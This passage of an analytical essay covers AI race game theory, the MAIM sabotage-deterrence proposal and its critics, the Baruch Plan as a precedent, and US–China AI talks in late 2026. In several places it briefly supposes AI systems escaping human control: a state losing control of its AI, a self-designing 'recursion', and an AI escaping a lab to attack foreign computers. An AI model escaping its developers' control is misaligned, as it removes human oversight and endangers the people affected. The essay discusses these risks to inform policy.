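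They think these numbers understate the danger to the winner, which could lose control of its own AI or provoke a war. In their corrected version, each state gets 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets only 3, and the other still gets 0. A state now does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will hold back too. They warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so the one in three is just an illustration. But reassurance is useful here, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state would race even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't.

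Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race could cause a war before anyone had superintelligence. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might be quicker to launch in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. They think a deliberate attack to stop a rival's project is less likely, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. This could change if one side saw the other's AI going through an intelligence explosion.

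### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would threaten to disable a rival's AI project before the rival could use it to become dominant. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think governments could make it fairly stable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

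Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea of deterring rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They most want to deter a "recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design their own successors without human help. They say today's projects are easy to disrupt because the data centres are too big and hot to hide underground, security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. Under their proposal, a state could start with spying and minor disruption, go on to larger cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. States would tell one another in advance what they would respond to, and let others see enough of their projects to prevent panic.

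Despite its name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows the difference with a formula. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy and winning a prize worth V, and the attacker suffers damage D if the strike fails. Ignoring other losses, the attacker gains only if V is greater than (1 − π)D/π. If π is 10 per cent and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 900. But a state that has lost the race to AGI may be unable to retaliate, so the winner would have little to fear. Threats therefore have to work before anyone wins, which is why MAIM relies on attacking early.

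Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that deterrence by sabotage would be much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the plan assumes. Deterrence also requires each side to know how far the other has got, and in the race model that knowledge makes both take more risks.

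The threat of sabotage might also fail to deter anyone. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could be risking nuclear war by sabotaging an American data centre. Wildeford and Delaney note that Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja quote researchers at RAND, who object that a state that ignores the threat loses at most its AI programme, which it would also lose by giving in, so it may as well carry on.

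If success is worth 100 to a state and sabotage would work 70 per cent of the time, carrying on is worth 30 on average and stopping is worth nothing. The threat of sabotage would change the state's mind only if successful sabotage did at least 43 in further damage, beyond ending the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the programme would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, and that it would justify harsher measures by refusing every warning. They also argue that vague threats can work. Nobody has said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring an American nuclear response, and no state has tested this.

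They are more convincing when they say that building superintelligence creates the danger, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. A frightened state might attack without warning if nobody had discussed what it would tolerate. Even so, sabotage would probably only delay a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would continue to improve, so the same work would later need only smaller sites, which are harder to find. If projects also became very resistant to hackers, missiles would be the only remaining threat.

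### Is a coalition harder to deter than one state?

A coalition would be harder to disable by force. Its data centres would be in several countries, and five of MacAskill's nine founders belong to NATO, so a missile aimed at a Dutch site could start a war with the whole alliance. Its sites could also back one another up. If China had an 80 per cent chance of disabling any one site, and the attempts were independent, its chance of disabling all ten sites would be about 11 per cent. They might not be independent, though, since one flaw in shared software could expose every site.

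This strength could alarm China more. MacAskill's project would seek a monopoly, which looks very much like the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter. If China thought it would soon be unable to stop such a project, it would have a reason to act before the sites were built.

On the other hand, a coalition would be easier to pressure without violence. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. If major decisions needed six of the nine founders, as in MacAskill's summary, those four could block the deployment of a model. China might get further by threatening their exports than by attacking a data centre. Such pressure would be bad for the coalition if it needed to act quickly, but it might give China enough influence to feel safe without sabotage.

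A coalition would also have fewer potential saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even America's allies would be gravely worried by a recursion in the United States, because they would suffer if it got out of control. An American project might therefore risk sabotage by Britain and Germany as well as China. In a coalition, those governments could object by voting or shut down their own part of the project.

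### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the US delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations a monopoly on dangerous atomic work that would include his country's main rival, the Soviet Union. An international authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect other atomic work. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

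The Soviet Union replied to Baruch's plan five days later with its own proposal. It wanted a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing bombs within three months, before anyone had agreed on inspections, and it insisted on keeping the veto. In July the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a version of Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

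The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs, and trust the Americans to give them up at the end. It would also have lost its veto in a United Nations where America's friends had most of the votes. The Americans didn't want to disarm first and hope that Stalin would let inspectors in. Destroying the bombs gradually, with some given up at each stage of inspection, might have helped. But Stalin already had an urgent bomb programme and good spies inside the American one, and he may not have wanted any plan that stopped him from catching up.

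### A project open to every power

Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly on AI is worth reconsidering because the alternatives also have problems. One alternative is a treaty in which every country limits its own AI and lets others check. The researchers know of no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nuclear inspectors mostly visit regional powers, and great powers have not accepted inspections as intrusive. Checking is especially difficult for hacking tools, which lose most of their value once a rival has seen them. A monopoly would avoid many of these problems, though each member would give up some sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

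Including China would remove its main reasons to race, steal the weights or attack. It could also make the project safer for the other members, because China is much less likely than Britain or Japan to go along with an American president who wanted to seize it. China doesn't need American protection and has its own experts. A project that included China and other large countries would also represent far more of the people its decisions affected.

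China would have little reason to accept the invitation in MacAskill's plan, however, because its votes would rarely matter. Even if it bought all 23 per cent of the shares on sale, and every country with part of the reserved 10 per cent voted with it, the nine founders could still pass any major decision without them. The Soviet Union refused a similar position in 1946.

A veto would fix this but could lead to deadlock. If three powers had vetoes and each approved a typical proposal 80 per cent of the time, about half of all proposals would pass. With five powers, as on the Security Council, only a third would. Deadlock over training a stronger model would cause delay, but if stopping a dangerous model also required unanimous consent, a single government could keep it running. The founders could therefore give each great power a veto over starting new training and let a smaller group order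 a pause, though members who wanted to go faster might then leave and race.

Concessions on the model spec would be harder to avoid. China's government would be very unlikely to accept an AI that helped its citizens organise an opposition party, and democracies shouldn't agree to one that helped catch the organisers. The members might compromise by letting each government set the rules at home, but that would leave more than a billion Chinese people without protection from their government's use of AI. This compromise would also help any elected leader who wanted AI loyal to himself.

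Multi-sovereign deterrence would include China without putting it on a board with its rivals. Several states would each keep the means to stop the others' most dangerous work. The United States and China could run separate projects, each keeping some of its chips on neutral territory, where the other could switch them off. They wouldn't have to trust each other's courts or votes, or agree on a common spec. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to develop in roughly this direction, because rivals that can already disrupt each other have a reason to agree on inspections. But either side could use its switch to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. The arrangement would also fail if one side built a second project that the other couldn't find.

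### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about sharing control of it. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help if an AI escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

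On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reached their understanding on military AI. The next day Bessent said it meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that the written statements after the talks didn't include it. In the Chinese state news agency's broader and vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

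An officer with ten seconds to approve targets chosen by an AI might count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people. The understanding also doesn't cover training, so either country could build superintelligence without breaking it.

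Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Nvidia's H200 is the best AI chip that China can buy with a licence. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

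In the race model, these limits lengthen the American lead, which would let the United States be more careful, but they also give China more reason for enmity. If the lead grew from 0.6 to 0.72 while enmity grew from 0.8 to 0.96, the leader's safety would stay at 0.75.

So far China has tried to contain its dispute with the United States over chips. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures before the summit, but Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and the two sides promised to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Their armed forces met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss maritime safety, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

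On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", though it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time this year. Their trade truce needs renewing by 10 January, shortly after a new Congress takes office, and Democrats have signalled they will press for stricter chip controls.
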